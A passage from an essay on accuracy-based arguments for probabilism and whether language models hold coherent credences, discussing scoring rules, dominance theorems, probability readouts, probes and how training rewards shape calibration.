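The expected penalty is lowest at x = 0 when p is below 1/2, and at x = 1 when p is above 1/2. For p = 1/3, moving from a credence of 1/3 to 0 lowers the expected penalty from 4/9 to 1/3. An agent who does this for all three outcomes ends at (0, 0, 0). The score therefore favors rounding credences to 0 or 1, and the rounded credences need not be coherent.

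With two outcomes, the weather system's credences of 0.6 and 0.6 have a total penalty of 1 on this score, whatever the weather. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have the same penalty, so the system would gain nothing by moving to them.

Norton studies a family of scores that raise the absolute difference to some power. An exponent of 1 gives the absolute difference itself, and 2 gives the Brier score. Suppose a forecaster must give the same credence to each of r outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. For an exponent n above 1, the credence with the lowest penalty is

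x = 1 / (1 + (r − 1)^(1/(n − 1)))

For three outcomes, this gives the following results, with the limiting case of exponent 1 added:

| Exponent | Best equal credence | Sum of the three credences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.200 | 0.600 |
| 1.99 | 0.332 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 1 |
| 2.01 | 0.335 | 1.005 |
| 3 | 0.414 | 1.243 |

The sum can be much further from 1 when there are more outcomes. With 28 outcomes and an exponent of 4, the best equal credence is 1/4, so the credences add up to 7. Norton concludes that the idea of accuracy alone determines very little and that the results come from the choice of score. The table supports him on exact coherence, since only an exponent of 2 gives a sum of exactly 1, but exponents close to 2 give sums close to 1.

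### The charge of circularity

Norton's main objection is that strictly proper scores favor probabilities from the start. Brier and later writers designed them for forecasters whose probabilities they assumed to be coherent, but an argument for coherence cannot assume this. Strict propriety requires every coherent set of credences to have the best expected score when the expectation is calculated from those same credences. It does not require this of incoherent credences.

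The requirement is also narrow. Let g₀(x) be the penalty for credence x in a falsehood and g₁(x) the penalty for credence x in a truth. If both functions are smooth, strict propriety requires

g₁′(x) = −g₀′(x)(1 − x)/x

Choosing one function therefore fixes the other, up to an added constant. If the penalty for falsehoods is x², the penalty for truths must be (1 − x)² plus a constant. If the penalty for falsehoods is x³, the penalty for truths must be (1 − 3x² + 2x³)/2 plus a constant. Pairing x³ with the more obvious choice, (1 − x)³, does not give a strictly proper measure.

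Norton adds that these scores can reward people for misreporting incoherent credences. Suppose someone has credence 0.8 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, and uses these numbers as weights to calculate their expected Brier penalty. Their expected penalty is lowest if they report 2/3 and 1/3, which are their credences scaled to add up to 1.

He also argues that every proof of probabilism must fail in a similar way, because its premises have to be at least as strong as its conclusion. But every valid argument has premises at least that strong. An argument is damagingly circular only if nobody would accept its premises without already accepting its conclusion, so whether the accuracy argument is damagingly circular depends largely on whether strict propriety has independent support.

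Joyce defends propriety by proposing that a score should never make clearly rational credences "modest". Someone's credences are modest if they lead that person to expect a better score from some other set. Modest people are in an awkward position, since their own beliefs give them reason not to rely on those beliefs. For example, someone who knows that a die is fair can reasonably give each face a credence of 1/6. On the absolute-difference score, they would expect to do better by giving every face a credence of 0, even though one face must come up.

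Joyce's second principle is that a score should not rule out any coherent set of credences in advance. For any probabilities, someone could learn that they are the objective chances and, with no other relevant evidence, rationally adopt them as credences. Together, the two principles imply that anyone with coherent credences should expect them to score better than any others, which is strict propriety.

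The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two objections to the argument from chances. Hájek doubts that every coherent set of credences could match the chances, because some propositions, such as those about ethics, mathematics or the chances themselves, may not have chances. The other objection is that a parallel argument would protect incoherent credences. Suppose a mischievous god convinces someone that a certain incoherent set is the only rational response to their evidence. If they should then adopt that set, no acceptable score could make it dominated. The natural reply is that people should follow such advice only when the credences are coherent, but this assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. Joyce could answer that knowing the chances is an ordinary situation, whereas the god's advice may be false.

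Joyce's 2009 theorem replaces strict propriety with the weaker condition that no other credences do at least as well as a coherent set in every situation. Joyce strengthened this condition to exclude ties in a later note, because the proof needs it. The theorem covers a set of outcomes exactly one of which must happen, and it requires penalties to be finite and continuous and to fall as credences move toward the truth. It does not cover the log score, which can be infinite. It is also still open to the charge of circularity, because the weaker condition rules out such rivals only for coherent credences. Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew made this objection in 2010, and Norton agrees.

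Pettigrew and Robert Williams defend strict propriety with a calibration test that does not single out coherent credences. If someone gives the same credence to every proposition on a list, the best such credence should be the proportion of the propositions that are true. When one of three propositions is true, for instance, it should be 1/3. Under the absolute-difference score it is 0, so that score fails the test. Pettigrew and Williams prove that the additive, continuous scores that pass are exactly the additive, continuous, strictly proper ones.

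If m out of N propositions are true, the total penalty for giving each a credence of x is m·g₁(x) + (N − m)·g₀(x). Dividing by N gives the expected penalty for a proposition with probability m/N, so a score that passes the calibration test also makes x = m/N the best credence for that proposition. The test seems less open to the charge of circularity than a direct appeal to coherent credences. But a critic could reply that proportions obey the laws of probability, so a score based on matching them would unsurprisingly favor coherence.

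Pruss develops Norton's objection by imagining someone who thinks that some incoherent credences are reasonable. She has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, but she avoids the earlier Dutch book by valuing combinations of bets as a whole. To value a combination, she starts with its lowest possible payoff. Then, for each higher possible payoff, she adds the increase over the previous one multiplied by her credence that she will receive at least that payoff. She therefore values a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at $60, and does the same for a ticket that pays $100 if it doesn't. But the two tickets together pay $100 for certain, so she values the pair at $100 and refuses to pay $120 for it.

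She may agree with Joyce that reasonable credences should not be modest. But her own credences are modest under the Brier score, because credences of 0.5 and 0.5 are sure to be more accurate by that score. She considers her credences reasonable, so she can conclude that the Brier score is the wrong measure of accuracy. Pruss proves that the same conflict arises for any score on which all incoherent credences are dominated, as long as she prefers whatever is sure to turn out better. She may be wrong about her credences, but Joyce's argument gives her no reason to think so, because the dispute is about which credences are reasonable.

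The theorem also needs strict propriety to hold for every coherent set of credences. If we think that nobody should ever be certain of rain, we have no obvious reason to require that someone with credences of 1 in rain and 0 in no rain expect those credences to score best. Pruss shows that one such exception is enough to undo the result. Suppose we keep the Brier score for coherent pairs of credences, but give every incoherent pair the penalties for being certain of rain, which are 0 if it rains and 2 if it stays dry. Someone with any other coherent pair still expects it to score strictly better than any rival. But no pair can score below 0 if it rains, so no incoherent pair is dominated. Pruss concludes that accuracy arguments provide some evidence for probabilism, but not very much.

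### Justifying coherence and predicting it

The accuracy argument for probabilism works best for people who already think that any coherent credences could be reasonable in some situation. They have grounds to accept strict propriety, and the theorem then gives them a reason to avoid incoherent credences. People who think that some incoherent credences are also reasonable can reject strict propriety instead.

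The prediction about AI needs much weaker assumptions than the argument for probabilism, because the training score need not be the right measure of accuracy. Developers may even have chosen the score because it favors probabilities, which would make it a poor basis for that argument but would not change its effect on the system.

The prediction depends on which score is used in training. A system trained to minimize the absolute difference on three equally likely outcomes would tend toward (0, 0, 0), and stronger optimization would make it less coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another score that does not support the dominance argument, a log score that penalizes only credences in true propositions. A system could score perfectly by giving credence 1 to every proposition, including both rain and no rain. Developers could prevent this by forcing the credences in competing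 outcomes to add up to 1, but those credences would then be coherent by design.

A score that is only roughly proper may be good enough for the prediction. In Norton's family of scores, an exponent of 2.01 leads to credences that add up to about 1.005, and few people would count an error that small against a claim about AI systems. But even this error is a problem for a philosophical argument that rational credences must be exactly coherent, unless there is some reason to prefer an exponent of exactly 2.

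### Infinitely many propositions

The theorem covers finite lists of propositions. Kelley (2020), in *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets*, extends part of it to countably infinite lists, whose propositions can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. She uses additive scores with a bounded penalty for each proposition, so her results cover the Brier score but not the log score. Every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that never does worse and sometimes does better. If the incoherent set's total penalty is finite in every situation, some coherent rival does better in all of them.

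Coherent credences can be dominated when the list of propositions is infinite. Suppose someone has credence 1/√(N + 1) that an unknown natural number is at least N, for N = 0, 1, 2 and so on. These credences are coherent, and they fall from 1 toward 0 as N grows. Whatever the number is, every proposition with a larger N is false and adds a Brier penalty of 1/(N + 1), so the total penalty is infinite. If someone is instead certain that the number is 7, their total penalty is the distance between 7 and the true number. That is always finite, so certainty that the number is 7 dominates the original credences.

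Kelley shows that this cannot happen when exactly one proposition on the infinite list is true, as in a list of exclusive outcomes. For such lists, credences are coherent if and only if they are undominated. Another solution is to give later propositions less weight. James Walsh proved that under a Brier score whose weights halve with each successive proposition, incoherent credences are dominated and coherent ones are not.

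Accuracy and betting arguments also give different results for infinite lists of outcomes. Someone might give credence 0 to every outcome on an infinite list, even though exactly one of them must happen. With three outcomes these credences would be incoherent, but with infinitely many they satisfy the axioms given earlier, which only cover sums of finitely many credences. Many mathematicians also require countable additivity, which extends the addition rule to infinite sums and excludes this case.

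This person's credences imply that she should be willing to give away, for each outcome, a ticket that pays $1 if that outcome happens. One of the tickets will pay, so she is certain to lose $1. But Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014) show in *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts* that no rival dominates her on the Brier score. Her total penalty is 1 whichever outcome happens. If outcome i happens, a rival with credences q₁, q₂ and so on has a penalty of 1 − 2qᵢ plus the sum of all the squared credences. If that sum is infinite, so is the rival's penalty. If it is finite, the credences shrink toward 0, so 2qᵢ is smaller than the sum for all but finitely many outcomes, and the rival does worse in each of those.

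Conditional credences are more vulnerable to dominance. In another example from Schervish and colleagues, someone has credence 1/2 in a proposition F but would become certain of F after learning the value of a particular whole number, whatever it was. This is possible without countable additivity. They add the Brier penalty for the credence of 1/2 to the penalty for the credence conditional on the number's actual value. The total is 0.25 if F is true and 1.25 if it is false. A rival who has credence 0.75 in F both before and after learning the number has totals of 0.125 and 1.125, so the rival dominates.

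Kelley notes that any incoherent set of credences on a countably infinite list of propositions is incoherent on some finite part of that list. The finite theorem applies to that part, so an incoherent AI system cannot avoid the result just because people could ask it infinitely many questions.

### One number for each proposition

The theorem also assumes that every proposition gets one precise number. Norton objects that this assumption needs its own justification, and so does the related assumption that we can always compare our confidence in any two propositions. Someone who knows almost nothing about tomorrow's weather may have no single degree of confidence in rain.

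This affects how we interpret (0, 0, 0). Joyce calls such credences logically inconsistent, because they amount to certainty that each outcome is false when one of them must be true. Norton replies that in the Shafer–Dempster theory of belief functions, a 0 for each outcome can represent complete ignorance. Each 0 is then the lower end of a range from 0 to 1, and the person is not certain that any outcome is false.

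Scoring rules like the Brier score do not apply directly to ranges. Suppose a system gives "between 0.4 and 0.7" for rain and the same range for no rain. We can pick a coherent pair of numbers from these ranges, such as 0.6 and 0.4, or an incoherent pair, such as 0.6 and 0.6. If it rains, the Brier penalty for the first range could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.36, depending on which number we score. Before asking whether the system's credences are dominated, we would have to decide how to score a range and when two ranges count as coherent.

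Training with the Brier score avoids this problem by scoring one number at a time, so the system has to produce a number even if nothing inside it corresponds to a precise degree of confidence. The theorem then applies to the numbers the system produces.

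## Do AI systems have credences that could be coherent?

The theorems are about the credences of one believer at one time. If one person has credence 0.6 in rain and another has credence 0.6 in no rain, neither is incoherent. A person who at breakfast expects rain that evening, but has changed their mind by lunchtime, isn't incoherent either. So before calling a language model incoherent, we need to know which numbers are its credences and whether they belong to the same believer at the same time.

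### Three ways to get a probability out of a model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) that could come next. These probabilities always add up to 1 because the last step of the calculation rescales them. As credences about the next token, they are coherent by design. The design doesn't guarantee coherence in any credences the model may have about rain or medicine, which researchers look for in three main ways.

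The simplest way to measure a model's credence is to ask how confident it is and take the number it states. The software picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, so the same question may get 70% once and 80% the next time. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, conclude that a single stated number is an unreliable guide to a model's credence, even if the model has one. Researchers can ask many times and count how often each answer comes up, but the result depends on settings the user chooses.

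One of these settings is the temperature. A temperature below 1 makes the most likely tokens even more likely. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and we ask a model about each in a separate yes-or-no question. If "yes" has a probability of 1/3 each time, the answers are coherent. At a temperature of 0.5, each "yes" falls to 0.2, and the three add up to 0.6 instead of 1. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and sampling from all the tokens. Even then, they write, nobody has explained why the share of "yes" answers should match a credence.

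Researchers can also read token probabilities directly. They might ask "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and take the probability of "yes" as the model's credence that he did. But the model could also have agreed by saying "sure" or "absolutely", so perhaps they should add those probabilities. Some of the probability goes to irrelevant words, so perhaps they should also divide by the total probability of all answers meaning "yes" or "no". This still ignores words such as "probably" and "unsure", which express degrees of confidence. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Rewording the question can also change the token probabilities.

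The third readout is a probe, a small separate program that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. To build one, researchers typically run many statements through the model, record the activations, and train the probe to distinguish statements labeled true from those labeled false. The probe can then produce a probability for a new statement without the model generating any text. That probability depends on the researchers' labels as well as on the model.

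### Two readouts of the same model

*Beyond Calibration* compared stated and token probabilities on the same questions. Each of its 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For 100 items, the task was to decide whether one sentence made another definitely true, definitely false or neither. For the other 60, it was to decide whether passages from medical research supported a "yes" to the research question, supported a "no" or left it uncertain.

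The researchers asked whether each label applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. The tenth question was which of the three labels applied. Three labels on 160 items gave 480 pairs of a statement and its negation.

The researchers asked the questions of Qwen3.8-27B and Jev, a TypeSafe model that answers with a probability instead of text. For Qwen's first-token readout, they added up the probabilities of the tokens meaning "yes", did the same for "no", and rescaled the two totals to add up to 1. This is close to the rule that Keeling and Street criticize, but it ignored little of the probability here, since "yes" and "no" together typically had about 97% of it before rescaling. For the stated readout, they asked Qwen to write down a probability for each answer.

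| | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of a pair's sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average of the sum minus 1 | +0.054 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
| Pairs that miss 1 by more than 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with "yes" favored for both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" favored for both | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Qwen's two readouts err in opposite directions. Its first-token probabilities often favored "no" for both a statement and its negation. For example, they averaged 0.11 for claims that one sentence made another definitely true, and 0.42 for the negations of those claims. Its stated probabilities were more likely to favor "yes" for both. If Qwen has a single credence in each proposition, at least one readout must be inaccurate.

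The readout also affects how much accuracy Qwen could gain by becoming coherent. For a pair of credences whose sum is off from 1 by 0.293, becoming coherent can guarantee a Brier penalty about 0.043 lower. The guaranteed reduction is about 0.007 for a pair that is off by 0.122, and about 0.002 for one that is off by 0.064. Estimates of how strongly training would reward removing Qwen's incoherence therefore depend heavily on the readout.

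Jev came closest to coherence on negation, but its errors were about five times as large as random variation between repeated calls would produce. Its errors were largest when it was unsure. The sum of its answers to a question and its negation missed 1 by an average of 0.142 when its answer to the unnegated question was near 0.5, and by 0.018 when that answer was near 0 or 1. Qwen's first-token errors were about as large when it was confident as when it was not, which suggests that they came from how this readout handles negated questions rather than from doubt about the label.

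Jev did well on negation but not on every other law of probability. When asked a separate yes-or-no question about each of the three labels, it gave probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. When it was asked "which label applies?", its probabilities had to add up to 1 because of the format, but they differed from its yes-or-no probabilities by 0.09 on average.

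The study used one wording for each kind of question, so some of Jev's error on negation may be sensitivity to phrasing. Its probabilities for "not this label" and "one of the other two labels" differed by 0.060 on average, although both describe the same event. Qwen3.8-27B is a fairly small model, and the study ran it without step-by-step reasoning, so we can learn little about frontier models from the size of its errors. The disagreement between its readouts is more important here, because it shows that we can't infer a model's credences from one readout alone.

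### What probes have found

Researchers can use a probe to look for credences inside a model, though this may not settle whether the model has them. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to forecast news events, to predict whether the model's answer would turn out to be correct. On 3,020 forecasts, the probe had an average calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. When the model stated a confidence of about 0.93, it was right 70% of the time.

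The probe's better calibration may come from its training on thousands of forecasts whose outcomes the researchers already knew, rather than from better numbers that the model privately held. Someone who studied a weather forecaster's record could likewise learn that events she gives a 93% chance happen about 70% of the time. That person would have better-calibrated numbers than she does, even if she really is 93% confident. The probe was also no better than the stated confidence at separating this model's right answers from its wrong ones, which suggests that the two carried similar information on different scales. On another model, GLM-4.5-Air, the probe was better both at calibration and at separating right answers from wrong ones.

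*Cognitive Dissonance*, an earlier talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, similarly warns that when a probe outperforms a model's answers, hidden knowledge is probably not the explanation. The probe has learned from many labeled examples, while the model usually answers without any.

Other results from the forecasting study do suggest that the probe detects something the model uses. The researchers removed news articles from the model's prompt one at a time. In 460 cases, this moved the stated forecast by more than 0.05. In 107 of those cases, the written reasoning showed no change beyond ordinary variation, but the probe's output still moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time. When a larger version of the model had to answer without any reasoning, it stated nearly the same confidence as before and gave its usual answer on 67% of questions. So the stated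 confidence seems to come mostly from something present before the model writes out its reasons.

This probe estimates only whether the model's answer is right, so it can't show whether several credences are coherent with one another. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* used probes to test this on 12 open-weight models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. One set of probes estimated the probabilities that a statement was true, false or neither, with "neither" covering claims about invented things, such as a made-up city in a made-up country. Another set estimated conditional probabilities from sentences of the form "Given x, P".

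The researchers then checked whether the results for P, x and "P given x" could have come from a single probability distribution. They used a version of probability theory with three truth values instead of two. No model was exactly coherent on more than 0.21% of pairs in any subject area, but most pairs were nearly coherent. To make a typical pair coherent, each number would have to change by about 0.015 for claims about cities, 0.052 for claims about medicines and 0.062 for claims about word meanings.

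Some of this near-coherence may come from the probes. Their probabilities for "true", "false" and "neither" add up to 1 automatically, and the researchers labeled the "Given x, P" training sentences by a fixed logical rule, which made the labels consistent. A simpler type of probe gave less coherent results. The researchers warn that the numbers are estimates and do not identify a uniquely defined credence inside the model.

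### When does a number count as a credence?

One response to these difficulties is to treat the numbers only as outputs. A company that wants to flag doubtful answers needs a well-calibrated model, and a model could be well calibrated by imitating a well-calibrated person. Keeling and Street reply that researchers who attribute confidence to models usually mean it literally. Many of them say they want models to report their own confidence honestly, which makes sense only if the models have some. But the researchers could mean this literally and still be wrong that models have confidence.

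Realists about credences hold that credences are real states that help cause behavior. Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have such states but consider the evidence inconclusive. A model that can navigate a simulated room through text commands, and then describe the room, may have degrees of confidence about where things are, or it may instead rely on statistical patterns in language. Probes show that activations carry information about truth, but a state can carry such information without being a belief. For instance, if models had desires and tended to desire true things more than false ones, a probe could detect those desires too.

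In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reject the common argument that a language model can't have beliefs because it only predicts text. They reply that skeptics confuse what training rewards with how a model gets the reward. Evolution favored humans who left more descendants, and keeping track of the truth helped them do so. The usual ways of measuring human credences, such as de Finetti's, use money to encourage honest answers. They don't work on a language model, which can't receive a payment and may not care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look inside the model and propose four conditions for an internal state to count as belief-like.

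- **Accuracy:** the state should match the truth on questions that the model ought to be able to answer.
- **Coherence:** the state should roughly follow the laws of logic and probability, and should not change when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading the state should work across subjects.
- **Use:** the model should use the state to decide what to write.

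All four conditions come in degrees, and existing probes have had trouble meeting them. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that were more than 80% accurate on common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. Other researchers found that even for statements about cities, the pattern of activations that separates true statements from false ones can differ between positive and negated sentences, which counts against uniformity.

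Researchers can test whether a model uses such a state by altering the activations and checking whether its answers change accordingly. If they push the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood, a model that uses it should stop recommending an umbrella in the rain. The belief-stability researchers tried a less direct test. They called a belief stable if it kept enough support when combined with most other claims that the model did not seem to reject. When a simulated user kept disagreeing, less stable beliefs moved more than more stable ones held with equal confidence in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the difference was statistically clear in only 11.

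The coherence condition creates a problem for the prediction. Herrmann and Levinstein note that the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis treat some coherence as a precondition for having beliefs. If so, a badly incoherent system would have no credences. Some researchers have also built probes by searching for states that give a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1. The coherence of such a state isn't evidence that the model became coherent, because the researchers selected it for being coherent.

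Interpretationists judge beliefs by behavior instead. On this view, a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well by supposing that it is rational and has that belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured beliefs this way. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, who is the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and how a social science experiment turned out. They used 16 prompts for each case, some asking for a probability and others asking for a decision or offering a bet.

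Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single hidden number z between 0 and 1 lay behind all 16 responses to a case. A higher z had to make one of the two decisions more likely, and stated probabilities had to cluster around z. They estimated z from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, z explained roughly 60–90% of the variation in the remaining responses. Predictions for weaker models were much worse. Allowing two hidden numbers did not detectably improve the predictions. They also found that stated probabilities were fairly good measurements of z, especially in highly capable models.

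This is the best evidence here that capable models have something like credences, at least on an interpretationist view. But each z concerns one proposition, so a model could act consistently on a credence of 0.6 in rain and on a credence of 0.6 in no rain, and still be incoherent. Conversely, a readout can make coherent credences look incoherent. If a model has credence 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, a readout that leans toward "no" could give 0.35 for each, which adds up to 0.70.

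### Whose credences are they?

Each new conversation with a language model normally starts from the same trained network, with no memory of earlier conversations. If we ask in one conversation how likely it is to rain, and in another how likely it is not to rain, the answers could come from one believer or from two.

The philosopher David Chalmers favors the second reading. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues that our conversation partner is a virtual entity tied to a particular thread of conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware, and that it has what he calls quasi-beliefs. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* explains the idea with an online shopping cart, which is real and keeps its contents even though many computers around the world run it at different times.

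Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, thinks that this continuity is an illusion. Ten steps of a conversation might run in ten data centers, with only the transcript connecting them. He compares this to seeing a different doctor at each appointment, who has read the notes from the last one. Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, reply that two running copies of a model are exact duplicates, unlike two doctors. They also attribute beliefs to the character that a model plays, which they say the user and the model create together, much as players do in Dungeons & Dragons.

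If beliefs belong to the characters a model plays, different roles can involve different believers. A model playing an optimist might give rain a credence of 0.2, and the same model playing a pessimist might give it 0.8, without either character being incoherent. If beliefs belong to the underlying model instead, its answers in a role may be no better evidence of its beliefs than an actor's lines are of the actor's beliefs. Either way, a fair test of coherence should keep the role fixed.

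If we ask both questions in one conversation, a model that has just given 60% for rain can subtract that from 100 to get its answer for no rain, so the second answer may show only that it can subtract. Its credences may also have changed between the two questions. Smolin and Wilder let models reason for a while, then split the conversation into separate copies and questioned each one. They found that beliefs changed meaningfully as the reasoning went on.

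We can avoid this problem by copying a conversation at a single point, asking one copy about rain and the other about no rain, and comparing the answers. Both copies have the same history up to the question, so the answers show what the system was disposed to say at that point. We can't do this with a person. The simplest case is to ask each question in a fresh conversation, where the only shared history is the background information that comes before the question.

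*Beyond Calibration* used fresh requests in this way, then put all ten of an item's questions to Jev in a single request. Jev's average error on negation stayed at 0.064, so asking the questions separately doesn't fully explain its incoherence. However, the company hasn't published Jev's design, and we don't know whether questions in the same request affect one another.

### What incoherent answers show

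Suppose careful testing finds that a model gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, with the role and history held fixed. If these numbers are only outputs, not credences, the incoherence is a fault in the outputs, and the dominance theorem still applies to them. The prediction can then be restated as a claim about the probabilities that capable systems will output. That version is easier to test, but it has to specify how the probabilities are read out, since Qwen would be far more coherent on one readout than on the other.

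A realist could explain the finding by saying either that the model has incoherent credences or that the readout distorts coherent ones. The case for incoherent credences is stronger if several readouts err in the same direction and if the model acts on the numbers. Qwen's readouts err in opposite directions, so they are weak evidence about any credences it has.

For an interpretationist, small errors may be noise around a belief that still predicts behavior well, as they are in people, but large errors count against the model having beliefs at all. Some decision theorists define credences as whatever probabilities best represent an agent's choices, which makes credences coherent by definition. On views like these, the claim that capable systems with credences will hold coherent ones is almost trivial. The substantive prediction is that capable systems will come to have credences, and Smolin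 and Wilder's comparison of weaker and stronger models supports this for one proposition at a time.

Coherent answers need to be interpreted just as carefully. A system that assigned probability 1/3 to every label in *Beyond Calibration* and 2/3 to every negation would pass all of the paper's tests without using the content of any item.

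## Does training score credences in the way the theorems assume?

The theorems assume a score that compares credences in a fixed list of propositions with the truth. Developers train language models in stages that score different things. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge body of text. In later stages, developers mostly use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses and training makes those that earn higher rewards more likely.

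### Pretraining scores predictions of text

Pretraining uses the log score, which is strictly proper, so a model does best by assigning "yes" a probability of 0.6 if "yes" comes next 60% of the time. But the model predicts whether "yes" comes next in the text, which can differ from whether "yes" is the right answer.

Suppose a body of text contains many answers to the questions "Is it A?" and "Is it not A?", and 60% of the answers to each are "yes". This could happen if people tend to agree with whatever someone asks them, or if they mostly ask about things they already suspect. With nothing else to go on, a perfect predictor of this text gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 after either question. If we read these numbers as credences in A and not-A, they are as incoherent as the weather system's. Yet becoming coherent would raise the predictor's average log penalty from about 0.673 per answer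 to at least 0.693, the penalty for the best coherent pair, 0.5 and 0.5.

This is consistent with the dominance theorem, which applies to the events that training scores. Here those events are two appearances of the word "yes" in different exchanges, and both can happen. The possible situations therefore include (1, 1) and (0, 0) as well as (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their convex hull is a square that contains (0.6, 0.6), so the predictor's credences about the text are coherent. They become incoherent only when we treat them as credences about A.

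Real text may be more consistent than the text in this example. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein points out that people who accept A usually also accept "A or B", so accurate predictions of text should tend to respect logical relations. If everyone in the example had answered both questions consistently, the two shares of yes answers would have added up to 100%. The example works only if different people answered the two questions, or people answered them on different occasions, as is common in text from the internet.

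Pretraining can still produce useful probabilities about answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the samples as the model's confidence. Models with only pretraining were well calibrated by this measure when they answered in a word or a sentence, although nobody had trained them for calibration.

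The proposed explanation is that pretraining makes all the easy improvements to a model's predictions. Suppose that on questions where 70% of a model's answers agree, the shared answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its log penalty by moving some probability away from that answer. To do this, it needs information, before it starts writing, about which answer it is likely to give. Calibration was unreliable when models reasoned step by step, which makes the final answer hard to predict. It was also unreliable after later training with reinforcement learning.

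A similar argument could support coherence, but only where removing an incoherence improves predictions of the text. In the example about A, removing the incoherence does not improve them. The predictor in that example is also perfectly calibrated, since "yes" follows 60% of the time when it gives "yes" a probability of 0.6.

### Are next-word predictors bound to be incoherent?

Goldstein's main argument is that a system that works by predicting the next word is guaranteed to state incoherent probabilities. He imagines asking a model, in separate conversations, for the probabilities of A, B, and "A or B", where A and B cannot both be true. The model divides its probability among three hypotheses about the right answers, each of which is coherent.

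| Hypothesis | Model's probability for it | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

If the software always picks the most probable answer, the model outputs 30% for A and 40% for B. Coherence then requires 70% for "A or B". But the second and third hypotheses both give 30% for "A or B" and have a combined probability of 0.6, so the model outputs 30%. A bettor who used these outputs as prices would pay $70 for two $100 tickets, one on A and one on B, sell a $100 ticket on "A or B" for $30, and lose $40 whatever happened.

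Picking answers at random does not help, because three separate draws from the table are coherent only about 17% of the time. A person with the same uncertainty would normally give the weighted averages, which are coherent.

The argument's first main assumption is that the model's token probabilities respect the logical relations between propositions. Predicting text doesn't guarantee this, as the example about A shows, though Goldstein argues that a model that broke these relations to make its answers coherent would predict text less accurately. The second is that the model is uncertain enough to give no hypothesis a probability above 0.5, and that the less likely hypotheses agree in the right places.

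The second assumption is harder to defend for the models people use today. Goldstein argues that text about likelihoods is as varied as text about anything else, so a good predictor will spread its probability over several answers. But developers also train models on more than text prediction, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) notes that this later training often makes a model concentrate its probability on a single answer. A model that put nearly all its probability on "21%", "25%" and "46%" would answer coherently almost every time, even though it still produced one token after another. A suitable reward, such as one with a Brier penalty, could favor this. If A has a 21% chance given the model's information, saying 30% raises the expected penalty by 0.0081.

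Some of the incoherence also comes from how the software picks an answer. *Six misconceptions about large language models* distinguishes the distribution a model learns from the samples a particular setup draws from it. In Goldstein's example, the average of many sampled answers would approach 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B". The distribution contains enough information for coherent answers, but picking a single answer discards much of that information.

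Goldstein accepts that a model could be coherent within one conversation, where it can take its earlier answers into account. His argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than his title suggests, namely that a model will often be incoherent if it imitates varied text and picks one answer in each of several separate conversations.

### Rewards for being right or being liked

For tasks with checkable answers, a common reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. This reward ignores any confidence the model states, so as a score for that confidence it is proper but not strictly proper.

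The same reward does affect token probabilities, and it pushes them toward extremes. *SanSi* (2026), a paper on models that choose among fixed options, explains that the expected reward is highest when all the probability is on one option. Suppose rain has a 0.7 chance and the model answers "rain" with probability x and "dry" otherwise. Its expected reward is

0.7x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.3 + 0.4x

This is highest at x = 1. As with the absolute-difference score, the reward favors rounding. If A and B exclude each other and each has a 0.4 chance, the best replies to separate questions about A, B and "A or B" are no, no and yes. The better a model optimizes the reward, the closer its probabilities of "yes" come to 0, 0 and 1, which are incoherent.

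In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured how this reward affects stated confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some relevant paragraphs to create uncertainty. They grouped the answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. On the training task, accuracy rose from 40% to 63% and this calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but the model remained overconfident. On six other sets of questions, the error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

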